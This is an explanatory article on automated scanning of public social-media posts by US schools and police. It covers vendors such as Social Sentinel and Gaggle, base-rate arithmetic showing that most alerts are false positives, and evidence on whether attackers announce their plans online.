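# Automated monitoring of public social-media posts by police and schools: privacy, surveillance and civil liberties

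## What is automated monitoring of public posts, and how does it work?

Automated monitoring of public posts is the use of software to scan social media for signs of violence, self-harm or other danger, and to notify officials when it finds them. A public post is anything on a platform such as Facebook, Instagram or Reddit that anyone can read without the author's permission. In the United States, school districts, universities, police departments and federal agencies buy this software, mostly from private companies, and seldom tell the people whose posts it scans.

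In December 2018, Amanda Lafrenais, a 31-year-old comic book artist in Clute, Texas, tweeted about her cats, "I would die for you." The local school district, Brazosport, had recently hired Social Sentinel, a company that scanned public posts by all users, including adults. *Schools Are Deploying Massive Digital Surveillance Systems. The Results Are Alarming* (Herold, 2019) reports that the company's algorithms flagged the tweet as a potential threat, and automated messages went to the district's superintendent, its chief of police and its directors of student services and guidance. District officials received nearly 140 such messages in the first eight months of that school year. Others concerned the film *Shooter*, a women's basketball "shooting clinic", a credit score that was "shooting up", and a notice from one of the district's elementary schools about a lockdown drill.

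The message that reached the superintendent is an alert, and the tweet is a flagged post. Since the tweet was harmless, the alert was also a false positive. The opposite error is a false negative, a real threat that the software does not flag. For example, a student might announce an attack in slang that the software does not recognize. How many false positives officials must read for each real threat depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all scanned posts that are real threats. A rough estimate comes from Navigate360, the company that now owns Social Sentinel, whose *Detect* product page says that 1 in 20,000 scans, or 0.005 percent, is "truly actionable". The base rate for threats of violence in public posts alone is probably lower, because the product also scans school accounts and looks for self-harm.

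### From post to alert

Vendors describe the process as a funnel. Social Sentinel's sales slides, *Alerting You to Threats Shared Publicly on Social Media* (2020), show a billion posts going in at the top. The software keeps those connected with the customer's "people, places, events", compares them with a library of phrases, and sends an alert when it finds a match.

The vendor first has to get the posts. It can pay a platform for a data feed, which delivers new posts as users publish them. It can buy them from a data broker, a company that collects and resells such material. Or it can scrape them, using a program to open public pages and copy their contents. A feed is convenient, but the platform can cut it off. After the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) investigated police use of monitoring tools in October 2016, the largest platforms cut off many vendors, and some of those went out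 of business, according to a fact sheet from Navigate360. In the same fact sheet, the company says its software cannot scan accounts set to private.

Next the software has to connect a post with a customer. Clues include the location in the author's profile, the accounts the author follows, and the words of the post. Social Sentinel's talking points for schools refer to matching posts with "listed school assets", presumably the names of schools, buildings and events. But Lafrenais's post named no school, so the link must have come from another clue, most likely where Lafrenais lived. This step determines whose speech a school district reads, and matching by location brings in every adult in the neighborhood who posts publicly.

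The software then scores the posts. The oldest method uses a list of phrases. Gary Margolis, Social Sentinel's chief executive, said in March 2018 that its library held more than 450,000 words and phrases. WBUR's *To Detect Threats And Prevent Suicides, Schools Pay Company* reports that the company built the library with specialists in linguistics, mental health and public safety, who studied material including the manifestos and posts of past school shooters. The company treats the contents as a trade secret, but customers have had some say in them. One school official told My TechDecisions of "a lot of back and forth" with Social Sentinel over which terms to flag and which would produce too many false alarms.

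A phrase list cannot distinguish "shooting" in a threat from "shooting" in a basketball notice, so vendors have added trained classifiers. Developers give a classifier many posts that people have labeled as threatening or harmless, and it learns which combinations of words go with each label. It then scores each new post, and the vendor or customer chooses the score that triggers an alert. A low threshold produces more false positives, a high one produces more false negatives, and no setting eliminates both.

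Navigate360's *Digital Threat Detection*, the current description of the product, advertises an engine that considers word order, grammar, slang and sentiment. Its alerts include a category and a confidence level. The company also says that it analyzes images together with text, which could help it detect a photograph of a weapon with an innocent caption, but could also lead it to flag a photograph of a toy weapon. The company's only claim about accuracy is that the engine "greatly reduces false positives", and it gives no figure.

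An operator can also use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to assess whether a post's author seems to mean harm. The operator gives the model the post, the replies around it and an instruction in plain language. Navigate360 has added an assistant named N.O.R.A. that helps staff interpret alerts. The company calls it "AI-powered" but doesn't specify the kind of model.

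Alerts arrive by text message, email or online dashboard, usually within moments. Navigate360 defines an alert as notice of a post, email, chat or document containing "direct harm language associated with your school". Because this definition is based on language, it would cover a song lyric or a joke, and whoever opens the alert has to judge what the author intended.

Some vendors employ reviewers to check flagged material before a customer sees it. Navigate360 does not, and presents the absence of human review as a privacy protection. Customers must then review the alerts themselves. In Arlington, Massachusetts, where police used Social Sentinel to look for threats against the town's schools, the department received between two and about ten alerts a day in 2018, and one detective went through them. The police chief showed WBUR an alert from that day about a resident's tweet containing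 the term "gun violence". The resident was arguing for gun control, and the chief immediately dismissed the alert.

That case was easy because the tweet was self-explanatory, but many are not. School Security Leadership's *How Schools Can Identify and Respond to Online Safety Concerns* (2026) points out that a screenshot can show what someone posted without establishing who wrote it, because the account may be anonymous or may have been hacked.

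If reviewers think a post may be serious, they can speak to the student or the family, or refer the matter to the police. In Brazosport, the district's police chief received every alert, so no one had to decide whether to involve the police. Referral can also happen very fast. Evergreen Public Schools in Washington state sent local police to a family's home in the middle of the night after software flagged one student's message to another, "Tomorrow it will all be over". Herold reports that the message was about a breakup. It was sent from a school account, not posted publicly, but an official reading a flagged tweet also has to interpret a few ambiguous words in very little time.

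Finally, the alert leaves a record with the vendor, the customer or both. The system can also keep harmless material. Navigate360 sorts some posts about current events, which do not meet its own definition of a threat, into a separate queue named "Discussions", where a district can study them "in aggregate and over time" to learn about the mood of its community.

### Scanning everyone, following someone, reading school accounts

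Police often choose a person first and then read whatever that person publishes, instead of searching a mass of posts to find a person, as in the process above. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute at New York University, obtained more than 1,000 pages of Boston police documents and found that officers in the department's Youth Violence Strike Force are instructed to monitor the accounts of gang members' relatives and "associates", even when nobody suspects those people of anything. Some commercial products support this approach. District Administration, a magazine for school leaders, listed a school product called Digital Fly that lets users create watch lists and search a person's social media history.

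Vendors of scanning software insist that scanning differs from monitoring. Margolis called Social Sentinel a "home alarm system ... for social media" and denied that it was a surveillance tool. Navigate360 has published a guide to the difference, *social media monitoring vs social media scanning*. Vendors argue that a scanner restricted to safety topics does not let a customer build a profile of an individual or search for whatever it likes. A system without free search is harder to misuse, but only if the restriction holds in practice. According to *When Safety Becomes Surveillance*, users of the Social Sentinel system could query posts on several platforms, and an investigation by *The Dallas Morning News* and journalists at the University of California, Berkeley, found that colleges had used it to track protesters.

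Software that scans students' school accounts and devices is different from social media monitoring, although news coverage often conflates the two. The best-known example comes from Gaggle, an Illinois company. In 2019 it scanned the files, messages and assignments that nearly 5 million students created on school-issued accounts and devices. This material is private, so scanning it is in one way more intrusive than scanning public posts. But students and parents generally have to accept a written policy before using the accounts, whereas Lafrenais had no such agreement with the Brazosport district. Figures on how often Gaggle is wrong come from schoolwork and student email, so they don't necessarily apply to public posts, which are mostly written by adults the school doesn't know.

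### Who sells the tools, and who uses them

Margolis, a former police chief at the University of Vermont, founded Social Sentinel with Steven Healy. The company once sold directly to police forces, but by 2018 it sold only to school districts, colleges and event arenas. In the case study *Social Sentinel*, Hultquist counts 37 universities as confirmed users since 2015 and notes that the real number may be much higher. Margolis has claimed use in one in four K-12 schools, according to the Free Speech Project's *Investigation shows campus police across the country used surveillance program*. Navigate360, a school safety company, later bought the firm, and the system was renamed Navigate360 Detect in 2020. The company now markets it as Digital Threat Detection. It scans Google and Microsoft school accounts as well as Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Reddit, so a single product can do two of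 the three jobs just described.

*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025), published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, is the fullest survey of the school market. The researchers searched government purchasing records and an index of education products, then narrowed 169 candidates to 14 companies that monitor students online and tie alerts to named individuals. Two coders reviewed copies of the companies' websites saved between February and June 2024. Ten of the 14 companies reported using AI to flag activity, and six reported having a human review team. Twelve reported monitoring students around the clock outside school. Four offered a "risk" or "wellness" score for each student, and 13 published no prices.

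Only three of the 14 companies (Navigate360, Safer Schools Together and Securly) said that they draw on public online content, and none of those three reported a human review team. The totals therefore mainly describe software that reads school accounts, and they overstate the extent of human review in the scanning of public posts. The study also relies on marketing material, as O'Daffer and colleagues acknowledge. It lists Gaggle among the companies without human reviewers, but Herold described Gaggle employees checking the most serious alerts in 2019. Either Gaggle changed its practice or its website didn't mention the reviewers.

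Police use is harder to count, since departments often describe their tools vaguely. Boston is unusually well documented because a 2021 ordinance requires the police to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology. Even so, in the city's annual report (City of Boston, 2025), the police said only that they look at platforms such as Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and Snapchat and use "publicly available applications" to do so more efficiently. A separate report to the council in July 2025 covered three "Social Media Analysis Tools".

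*Councillor Culpepper raises alarm over new police surveillance tools* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department had justified the three tools by citing the 2024 presidential election, then began using one of them, Chorus Intelligence Suite, again in February 2025 without naming a specific threat. The council voted in July 2025 to block the software. Police kept using Chorus and another tool, Site Feed, and in June 2026 they added a third product, LifeRaft, which councillors learned about in September. Part of this work takes place in the Boston Regional Intelligence Center, a fusion center where local, state and federal agencies pool intelligence. Its analysts also use accounts under false names, the Brennan Center found.

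Police in Henrico County, Virginia, also have LifeRaft, according to Henrico Citizen's *An inside look at Henrico Police’s new social media monitoring technology*. A speaker at a county meeting said it assigns threat scores and builds profiles from social media, according to a summary on Citizen Portal. This account is second-hand, and the vendor might describe the tool differently.

Federal agencies have gone further. *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) reported in December that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has authorized contractors to monitor public posts in real time for threats to its staff and buildings. A May 2025 Department of Homeland Security document allows the contractors to take screenshots, use facial recognition, locate users, search for deleted posts and draw up psychological profiles. They also classify posts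 that mention ICE as positive, neutral or negative. This is technically the same kind of scoring that school vendors use to look for despair or anger.

### Why institutions buy

The main reason schools monitor public posts is fear of a school shooting. Before the attack that killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, Nikolas Cruz, the former student accused of it, had posted pictures of weapons on Instagram and written about wanting to kill people. Researchers use the word "leakage" for an attacker's disclosure of intent to others before an attack. After such a case, a superintendent will find it very hard to explain why nobody was looking. Rachel Levinson-Waldman, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, compared the mood to the period after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and described an "understandable instinct to do whatever you can" that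 does not solve the problem.

Sellers know about this pressure. Social Sentinel warned administrators in its slides that if they do not hear about a threat first, parents and students feel uneasy, attendance drops and "media frames the story". The low price has also made it easier for schools to buy the service. Brazosport paid $18,500 a year for 12,300 students, about $1.50 each. Shawsheen Valley Technical High School in Massachusetts paid more per student, about $8 each for 1,300 students, but the total of roughly $10,000 was still far less than a counselor's salary.

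Suicide prevention is the other reason, and some administrators find it more convincing. Shawsheen's superintendent, Tim Broadrick, told WBUR that an early alert led counselors to a student with an imminent suicide plan, and that they got the student help. Margolis also preferred to stress self-harm, because school shootings are rare.

Parkland is still the example people cite for this technology, but it fits less well than sellers suggest. The words Herold quotes from Cruz's Instagram account don't mention a school or a date. A scanner searching for the school's name would have missed them, and one that used the author's location would have had to pick them out from everything else people nearby were posting.

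## How often are the alerts wrong, and what do they miss?

Most alerts about public posts are false positives. This would be true even of quite accurate software, because real threats are so rare.

Suppose software scans 1,000,000 posts, of which 10 are real threats, a base rate of 1 in 100,000. It catches 90 percent of the threats and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless posts, which is its false-positive rate. The software therefore flags 9 threats, misses 1, and also flags about 10,000 harmless posts. Its precision, the share of alerts that concern real threats, is about 9 in 10,000, or 0.09 percent.

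For half the alerts to be real, the number of false ones would have to fall from 10,000 to 9, a false-positive rate of about 9 in a million. Catching more threats would hardly help. If the software found all 10 but still flagged 1 percent of harmless posts, only 0.1 percent of its alerts would be real.

The base rate in this example is an assumption, but precision would be low even with a higher one. At Navigate360's rate of 1 in 20,000, five times as high, the same software would send 45 true alerts and still about 10,000 false ones, a precision of roughly 0.45 percent.

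A single school district receives far fewer alerts than this because its scanner keeps only posts connected with the area. But people who live near a school are presumably about as likely to post a threat as people elsewhere, so narrowing the search by location does not make each alert more reliable. A district whose scanner reads 10,000 posts would get about 100 false alerts and, on average, 0.09 true ones, so its officials would have to read about 1,100 alerts for each real threat.

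### The same calculation with odds

Statisticians often write this calculation as a multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a post is a real threat before the software scores it, here about 1 to 100,000. The likelihood ratio is the share of real threats that the software flags divided by the share of harmless posts that it flags, here 90 percent divided by 1 percent, or 90. An alert therefore raises the odds to 90 in 100,000, or about 1 to 1,100. The post is now about 90 times as likely to be a threat as it was before, but the alert is still almost certainly wrong. For an alert to be as likely right as wrong, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 100,000.

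Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, states the general rule. If π is the base rate and α is the precision that a user wants, then

likelihood ratio ≥ α(1 − π) / ((1 − α)π)

The rule holds for any method of sorting people or posts, including human judgment. At a base rate of 1 percent, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of 99 for half its alerts to be correct. Pollanen's data cover 4,743 people in Broward County, Florida, whom a program called COMPAS had scored for their risk of reoffending. Its "high risk" label for violence had a ratio of 4.3. A tool that scans posts may have a higher ratio, because a threat is at least explicit, but the base rate in the example above is a thousand times lower than 1 percent.

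Pollanen also proves that recalibration cannot solve the problem. Recalibrating a tool means adjusting its scores so that, for instance, 70 percent of the cases it scores at 70 percent turn out to be real. This makes the scores more accurate as probabilities, but the cases stay in the same order, so the likelihood ratio at any given cutoff stays the same. A vendor therefore does not make its alerts more precise by attaching a confidence level to each one. A stricter cutoff can raise the ratio, but the tool then misses more threats.

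Pollanen also finds that tools that count risk markers, such as past arrests, tend to give more points to people the police already watch closely, even if those people will never commit a violent offense. In an invented example, two groups reoffend at the same rate of 3 percent, but the precision is 64 percent for the lightly policed group and 11 percent for the heavily policed one. This result is relevant to products that combine a person's posts into a threat score, as LifeRaft reportedly does, but it doesn't apply to scanners that score each post separately.

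Scanning can be useful even if its precision is low. If an official needs one minute to dismiss a false alert, the alerts in the example take about 167 hours to read, or 18.5 hours for each real threat. Many people would accept that workload if it stopped an attack. But the calculation assumes that officials read the last alert as carefully as the first, and that a false alert does no harm beyond taking a minute of their time. Records from Social Sentinel's customers give reason to doubt both assumptions.

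### Two audits of Social Sentinel

For *Your Dumb Tweets Are Getting Flagged* (2019), BuzzFeed News asked more than 40 school districts for the alerts they had received. Many refused, but eight supplied more than 1,800 readable alerts, dating from May 2017 to September 2019. Most of the posts seemed benign, and the reporters wrote of "a tsunami of false positives", though they did not calculate a percentage.

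At least five officials in Katy, Texas, received an alert about a 13-year-old who had tweeted a mock death threat at a character in the sitcom *New Girl* for not falling in love. The teenager had moved to Washington state about three months earlier but still followed the old school's account. A more serious alert, sent to schools in Flagler County, Florida, concerned a person who promised to commit suicide.

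The Clear Creek district, near Houston, paid more than $64,000 for a year of the service and received no alerts about a credible threat. Its safety officers spent time on apparent cries for help from adults with no connection to its schools. "We would equate it to chasing ghosts," said Elaina Polsen, the district's chief communications officer. Chris Wynn, a security director at a California district, called the service's day-to-day usefulness "very, very minimal" but credited it with finding a suicidal student in its first month.

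The other audit was *Colleges spend thousands on AI to prevent suicides and shootings* (2022), by The Dallas Morning News with the Investigative Reporting Program at the University of California, Berkeley. The reporters approached dozens of public colleges, but only the University of North Texas and three Florida colleges provided the text of flagged posts. The reporters analyzed more than 4,200 posts from November 2015 to March 2019 and found none that seemed to contain an imminent, serious threat of violence or self-harm. One post, flagged to Gulf Coast State College, advertised a fishing tournament with a spear gun among the prizes.

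At the worked example's precision of 0.09 percent, 4,200 alerts would include about four real threats. A count of zero is slightly worse, and in a random sample it would put the precision below about 0.07 percent with 95 percent confidence. But this sample was not random. Public-records laws often let police withhold material from investigations, so the most serious alerts may be missing. The reporters could also judge only the words of the posts, and "imminent, serious" is a stricter standard than "worth a phone call".

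Users' estimates vary. Todd Simmons, an administrator at North Carolina A&T, put false positives at 90 percent. Ed Reynolds, the police chief at the University of North Texas, defended the system but estimated that 99.9 percent of its alerts required no action. A former Social Sentinel employee, who spoke anonymously, also said that 99.9 percent of the posts sent to clients were not threatening. A rate of 90 percent leaves one useful alert in 10, while 99.9 percent leaves one in 1,000. These figures were impressions rather than counts. A police lieutenant at the University of Texas at Dallas asked for data on the system's success rate, but the company employee who received the question did not answer it.

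The company defended its alerts by saying that it preferred false alarms to missed threats. "Our model is conservative because we don't want to miss anything," its spokesperson Alison Miley told BuzzFeed News, and J.P. Guilbault, the chief executive of Navigate360, later made the same point to The Dallas Morning News. The company also said that the software was sending fewer irrelevant alerts. It told Gulf Coast that it had eliminated more than half of them, then 80 percent, and by January 2019 it was telling schools 90 percent. Two months later, Gulf Coast received an alert about a tweet on Hamburger Helper, a packaged dinner mix. Even if the last figure was accurate, a 90 percent reduction would only cut the false alerts in the worked example from 10,000 to 1,000 and raise the precision to about 0.9 percent.

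Navigate360 called the newspaper's findings "significantly outdated". That is a fair objection to using them to judge today's product, since the newest college posts were more than three years old when the story appeared. But the company has not published a newer error rate.

Frequent false alerts also lead to missed threats, because people stop reading the alerts. Kennesaw State University in Georgia opened only 34 percent of the alerts it received between April and September 2020. If a college opens that share of its alerts at random, and the software catches 90 percent of threats, staff will see only about 31 percent of threats. The former employee said unread alerts were so common that company staff deleted the most irrelevant ones every day without customers noticing.

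### The figures from Lawrence, Kansas

The most widely quoted recent error rate is for Gaggle, a tool that scans students' school accounts rather than public posts. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press story that *Fortune* carried, examined its use in the Lawrence, Kansas, school district, with data the news agency obtained through a public-records request. Gaggle had alerted officials to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and the officials had judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. More than 200 were false alarms about homework. Gaggle also flagged a photography class's pictures as nudity, and the district later adjusted the settings.

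On these figures, about a third of Gaggle's alerts deserved some attention, a far higher share than in any estimate for Social Sentinel except perhaps the most generous. Gaggle had the advantage of scanning the writing of a known group of students, including private writing, where signs of distress are probably more common than in strangers' tweets. It also covered a wider range of problems, and an alert could count as an issue without involving a threat to anyone's life. School officials said the technology had detected "dozens" of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If all of those fell within the same ten months, they would make up a few percent of the alerts.

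In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations for mental health evaluation, about one for every seven alerts. That figure doesn't measure how often the hospitalizations were justified.

The Lawrence numbers are available only because the district kept track and the Associated Press asked for them. Lurye notes that companies closely guard such information, and O'Daffer and colleagues found little research on whether school surveillance works. The numbers are also for Gaggle, which Lawrence no longer uses. According to Schneider (2026), in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*, the district quietly replaced it with a similar service, ManagedMethods, while students were suing over the surveillance. A jury trial is scheduled for January 2027.

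### Do newer language models change the result?

Language models are clearly better than word lists at finding threats. The evidence that they raise fewer false alarms is weaker.

Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts*, trained three small open language models on 915 threatening texts mixed with various numbers of harmless ones. They compared the models with older methods, including one that weights the words in a text by how distinctive they are. The published scores for one test imply that the best model, Llama-2, caught 79 of 93 threatening texts, while the word-weighting method caught 55. Each wrongly flagged 4 of 499 harmless texts. In another test, the harmless texts came from a collection that people had written to fool hate-speech detectors, and the best model, Mistral, wrongly flagged 11 of them.

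More recently, Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that platforms with young users can use to screen messages. Tuteliq engaged the consultancy that commissioned and paid for the study, but it had no editorial control. The test used 2,332 messages written by language models, and many of the harmless ones were designed to resemble harmful ones. On English text, the product caught 88.6 percent of harmful messages and flagged 1.3 percent of harmless ones. It was screening for fraud, gambling harm and bullying, not threats of violence, so its figures are only a rough guide.

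The table puts these results through the same calculation as before, with 10 real threats in a million posts.

| Detector | Threats caught | Harmless posts flagged | False alerts per million posts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 1% | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Word weighting | 59% | 0.8% | 8,000 | 0.07% |
| Llama-2 | 85% | 0.8% | 8,000 | 0.11% |
| Mistral, harder harmless texts | 81% | 2.2% | 22,000 | 0.04% |
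| Tuteliq Detect, English | 89% | 1.3% | 13,000 | 0.07% |

These figures may be too pessimistic for ordinary posts. Tuteliq Detect flagged none of the 99 everyday messages that were unrelated to the test's subjects. But 99 messages are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 3 percent, let alone to establish one of 9 in a million. To show a rate that low with 95 percent confidence, a tester would need to run about 330,000 harmless posts without a false alarm, far more than any of these tests used.

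A school that compares monitoring tools only by an overall score can miss large differences in their false-alarm rates. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a benchmark for software that looks for employees who may harm their own company, compared several language models on synthetic data. Two of them, DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B, had the same F1 score, a common measure that combines precision (the share of alerts that are correct) with the share of threats caught. But the paper reports a false-positive rate of 2.1 percent for DeepSeek and 81.3 percent for Llama.

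The best models of late 2026 are far stronger than Llama-2, from 2023, and could probably dismiss the tweets about Hamburger Helper and the fishing tournament easily. If a model wrongly flagged only 1 harmless post in 10,000, the worked example would produce about 100 false alerts for 9 true ones, a precision of 8 percent. That would be a great improvement for whoever reads the alerts, but to achieve it the model would have to handle sarcasm and exaggeration better than its predecessors. *Moderating Harm* (2025), which tested GPT, Gemini and Claude models on YouTube comments, found that sarcasm and exaggeration were typical causes of false positives in detecting cyberbullying.

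Reading posts more accurately reduces errors only up to a point, because people write violent things far more often than they mean them. Chen, Beland and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media*, had three people label each of 30,000 posts from political forums on Reddit, the right-wing network Parler and a forum for "incels", men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. A majority considered 243 posts (0.81 percent) violent. On Reddit, where moderators remove such material, the share was 0.12 percent. The labelers counted "I am going to kill you" as violent even if the author lived on the other side of the world and could never do it.

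At Reddit's rate, a million posts contain about 1,200 with violent wording. If 10 of those are real threats, only about 0.8 percent of the alerts from a perfect detector of violent wording would be real threats. To do better, the detector would have to identify which authors mean what they write, and the post often does not contain enough information to tell. A second program that reads the same words is likely to make many of the same mistakes, so the two likelihood ratios cannot simply be multiplied. New evidence about the author, which human reviewers might gather, can help more than a second program.

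Even the three people who labeled the posts disagreed about 676 of them, nearly three times as many as they finally classed as violent. They differed over jokes, implied threats and hypothetical statements such as "If X happens, then people should Y". A model trained on such labels learns from uncertain examples.

### What the software does not see

A catch rate of 90 percent applies only to posts that the software reads. It excludes threats in private accounts and on closed platforms, which may be numerous. Of the 1,206 alerts whose platform BuzzFeed News could identify, 1,180 were for posts on Twitter and only one was for a post on Instagram. Several school administrators told the reporters that they saw most threats on platforms more popular with teenagers, particularly Snapchat, which did not allow Social Sentinel to scan it. The mix of sources has probably changed since then, but the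 software still cannot read private accounts.

In August 2019, a 14-year-old in Winter Springs, Florida, posed on Snapchat with what turned out to be a BB gun and told others not to come to school the next day. His school district used Social Sentinel's monitoring software, but police learned of the picture from people who reported it. Shortly afterward, Social Sentinel sent an alert about a worried parent's comment on the school's Facebook page. Officials decided that the boy's threat was not credible, but the software would also have missed a credible threat posted the same way.

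Platforms run their own detection systems, so they may monitor posts that outside vendors can't access. Lurye describes a Florida girl who joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the comment, the company alerted the FBI, and police arrested the girl at school within hours.

The software can miss even a fully public threat if it cannot connect the post with a customer. BuzzFeed News obtained the reasons for the connection in 151 cases. The poster's profile gave a nearby location in 128 of them, the poster followed an account linked to the school in 46, and the post contained a keyword related to the school in only five. Some posts met more than one condition. A student who leaves the location blank and doesn't follow the school would therefore probably go unnoticed, and anyone planning an attack in secret could easily do both.

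Monitoring misses other threats because of how they are worded. The simple word-counting classifiers that Chen and colleagues tested often missed euphemisms, coded language and threats buried in long, otherwise peaceful posts, and had trouble with historical allusions, such as references to guillotines. Language models should do better here. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) found that, for drug-related posts, they mainly helped by finding more of the relevant posts, although sometimes with lower precision. The study also warns that no text analysis can establish from posts whether a person really uses opioids, because anything people write online may be untrue. Text analysis likewise cannot establish from a post whether a person who makes a threat means it.

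Monitoring software can also miss warnings from bystanders. Tuzhykov found that Tuteliq Detect caught 95.1 percent of messages from perpetrators but only 63.6 percent of reports by third parties about harm in progress. The test did not use the product's special settings for such reports. Still, a post saying that a classmate has a gun may matter more than anything the classmate writes, and software trained to recognize threats may overlook it.

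Nobody knows how many real threats the scanners miss, because a missed post leaves no record. Tips from students and parents give some indication. Clear Creek, where Social Sentinel had flagged no credible threat in a year, got 27 safety-related tips through its anonymous tip line in the first weeks of the next school year. Many were about threats made on Snapchat or by text message.

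## Are attacks announced in public posts, and does monitoring prevent them?

The case for monitoring rests mainly on how often attackers reveal their intentions beforehand. The U.S. Secret Service's *Protecting America's Schools* (2020) examined 41 attacks by students at US schools. *Developing Practical Responses to Social Media Threats Against K–12 Schools* (Moore, Jackson and colleagues, 2024), a report by the research organization RAND for the Department of Homeland Security, calculated that threatening communications preceded between 66 and 80 percent of those attacks. In a companion study of 67 averted plots, the figure was 94 percent. If attackers reveal their intentions this often, and teenagers spend hours a day online, it is reasonable to look for threats there.

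Software also has the advantage of speed. Of the 25 attackers who used a gun, 13 obtained it on the day of the attack or the day before. In such cases, a rumor that takes a week to reach the principal would come too late, whereas an automated alert usually arrives within moments.

The Secret Service had good information on the backgrounds of 35 attackers, 21 of whom had had suicidal thoughts. A system that gets help to suicidal students might therefore prevent an occasional attack without detecting a threat, and it would be worth having even if it only prevented suicides. Officials in Massachusetts and California have credited Social Sentinel with leading them to suicidal students. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) argues that monitoring also has promise against school shootings, citing a study of 62 million Japanese tweets that found social media data can be useful in suicide prevention.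 But a link between tweets and suicides across a country does not show that software can identify which author is in danger, and the Secret Service stresses that the vast majority of people with such symptoms never commit violence.

The argument's main weakness is that leakage does not have to be public, or even written. Scanning social-media posts could not have caught the threat made by one 12-year-old in the Secret Service study, who told a group of classmates that she wanted to kill a boy and stabbed him minutes later.

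### What preceded the attacks

Moore and colleagues first examined a broad set of cases from the K–12 School Shooting Database, which lists incidents involving guns in and around schools. They removed those that happened at night, in the evening or on days without school, which left 243 incidents in 2022. They could definitively trace only eight to social media activity, and five of those came from a TikTok "challenge" to shoot people at school with gel-pellet guns.

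The other three were more serious, but none clearly involved someone announcing a school attack in a public post. A student in Greenville, South Carolina, shared photos of himself with firearms before a shooting at his school. In Milwaukee, an adult shot five people outside a high school basketball game after an argument about a Facebook post. The third was the massacre at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. RAND counts the gunman's threatening posts, but according to an article carried by The Hill, he reportedly discussed the shooting in an Instagram chat and threatened girls through chat apps. Social Sentinel could not read private messages, so it would probably have flagged nothing.

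Eight in 243 is a minimum, because many of the incidents got only a few paragraphs in a local newspaper. It is also an unfair test of monitoring, because the 243 include sudden fights and accidental discharges, which nobody could have announced. Planned attacks are a better test. For these, RAND compared the two Secret Service studies with data from its own earlier study of mass attacks between 1995 and 2020, 72 of which targeted schools.

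| Data | Attacks or plots | Any threatening communication beforehand | Online communication | What "online" covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret Service, completed | 41 | 66–80% | 41–56% | Any "concerning" post |
| Secret Service, averted | 67 | 94% | 16% | Social media helped reveal the plotters' communications |
| RAND, completed or failed | 19 | 32% | 16% | Communication on social media or a web forum |
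| RAND, averted | 53 | 79% | 11–15% | The same; the higher figure adds direct electronic messages |

The online figures range from 11 to 56 percent, mostly because the researchers counted different things. For completed attacks, the Secret Service counted attackers who had posted anything worrying. For averted attacks, it counted cases in which social media helped reveal the plot. A plotter who posted constantly but was reported by a friend after a conversation would not count. So the lower figure for averted attacks, 16 percent compared with 41–56 percent for completed ones, does not mean that unsuccessful plotters post less.

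The two sets also cover different crimes. The Secret Service included attacks on a single person, while RAND's earlier study included only those aimed at four or more people. The Secret Service could also draw on investigators' files, where old posts are more likely to turn up than in press reports. RAND's data go back to 1995, before social media platforms existed.

The data on averted plots are also biased, because they include only plots that someone discovered, and people mostly discover plots that the plotter has talked about. Someone who tells nobody and then gives up the idea does not appear in the data. The 94 percent figure therefore overstates how often people who plan attacks disclose them.

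The figure most favorable to monitoring, 41 to 56 percent, is based on 18 attacks. In 17 of them the posts were "concerning", a word that can include posts that reveal no plan, such as a photograph with a gun. Only one of the 41 attackers, about 2 percent, shared his plan on social media, and he shared it with friends, so a scanner limited to public posts might have missed it. Other attackers tried to avoid notice. Nine used some form of deception, and one decided not to recruit help because asking might expose him.

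Even if half of all attackers post something concerning beforehand, such a post is also a poor predictor of an attack, because attackers are so rare. At that rate, if 1 student in a million is planning an attack and 1 in 100 harmless students posts something concerning, only about 1 in 20,000 students with such posts is planning an attack.

### Who threatens schools in public

Many people announce school attacks on social media, but nearly all of these threats are false. The FBI received reports of about 6,000 threats against schools in 2022, 60 percent more than the year before, and most were made on social media. Even if all three of the serious shootings that RAND traced to social media had been among them, they would have accounted for only one threat in 2,000.

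Threats against schools come in waves. In the month after the Parkland shooting, schools received as many as 70 a day. In December 2021, a rumored "National Shoot Up Your School Day" spread on TikTok and closed schools in several states, but RAND reports that no real threat came to light. School officials told the researchers that threats also increase around midterm and final exams, when students want a day off. In September 2026, *Viral ‘Cat in the Hat’ trend sparks school safety concerns in Texas* (Hartmann, 2026) reported that police and school districts across the state were warning families about another viral trend of threatening messages.

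Finding a hoax early gives officials more time to trace the author before rumors spread. In 497 threats that Moore and colleagues collected from news reports between 2012 and 2022, investigators identified the author at least 329 times, and in 191 of those cases it was a student at the threatened school. But schools have to treat a threat as real until they know it isn't, so a scanner that finds hoaxes nobody else has noticed could also cause lockdowns that would not otherwise have happened.

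Monitoring might not find many of these threats. News reports named the platform for 199 of the 497 threats, and 95 of these were on Snapchat. The only social platforms that Navigate360's product scans are Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Reddit. Facebook and Instagram accounted for only 56 of the 199 threats. Even if every threat on an unlisted platform had been on YouTube or Reddit, the product would have covered fewer than half of the 199, and only if the posts were public.

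### Claims of prevention

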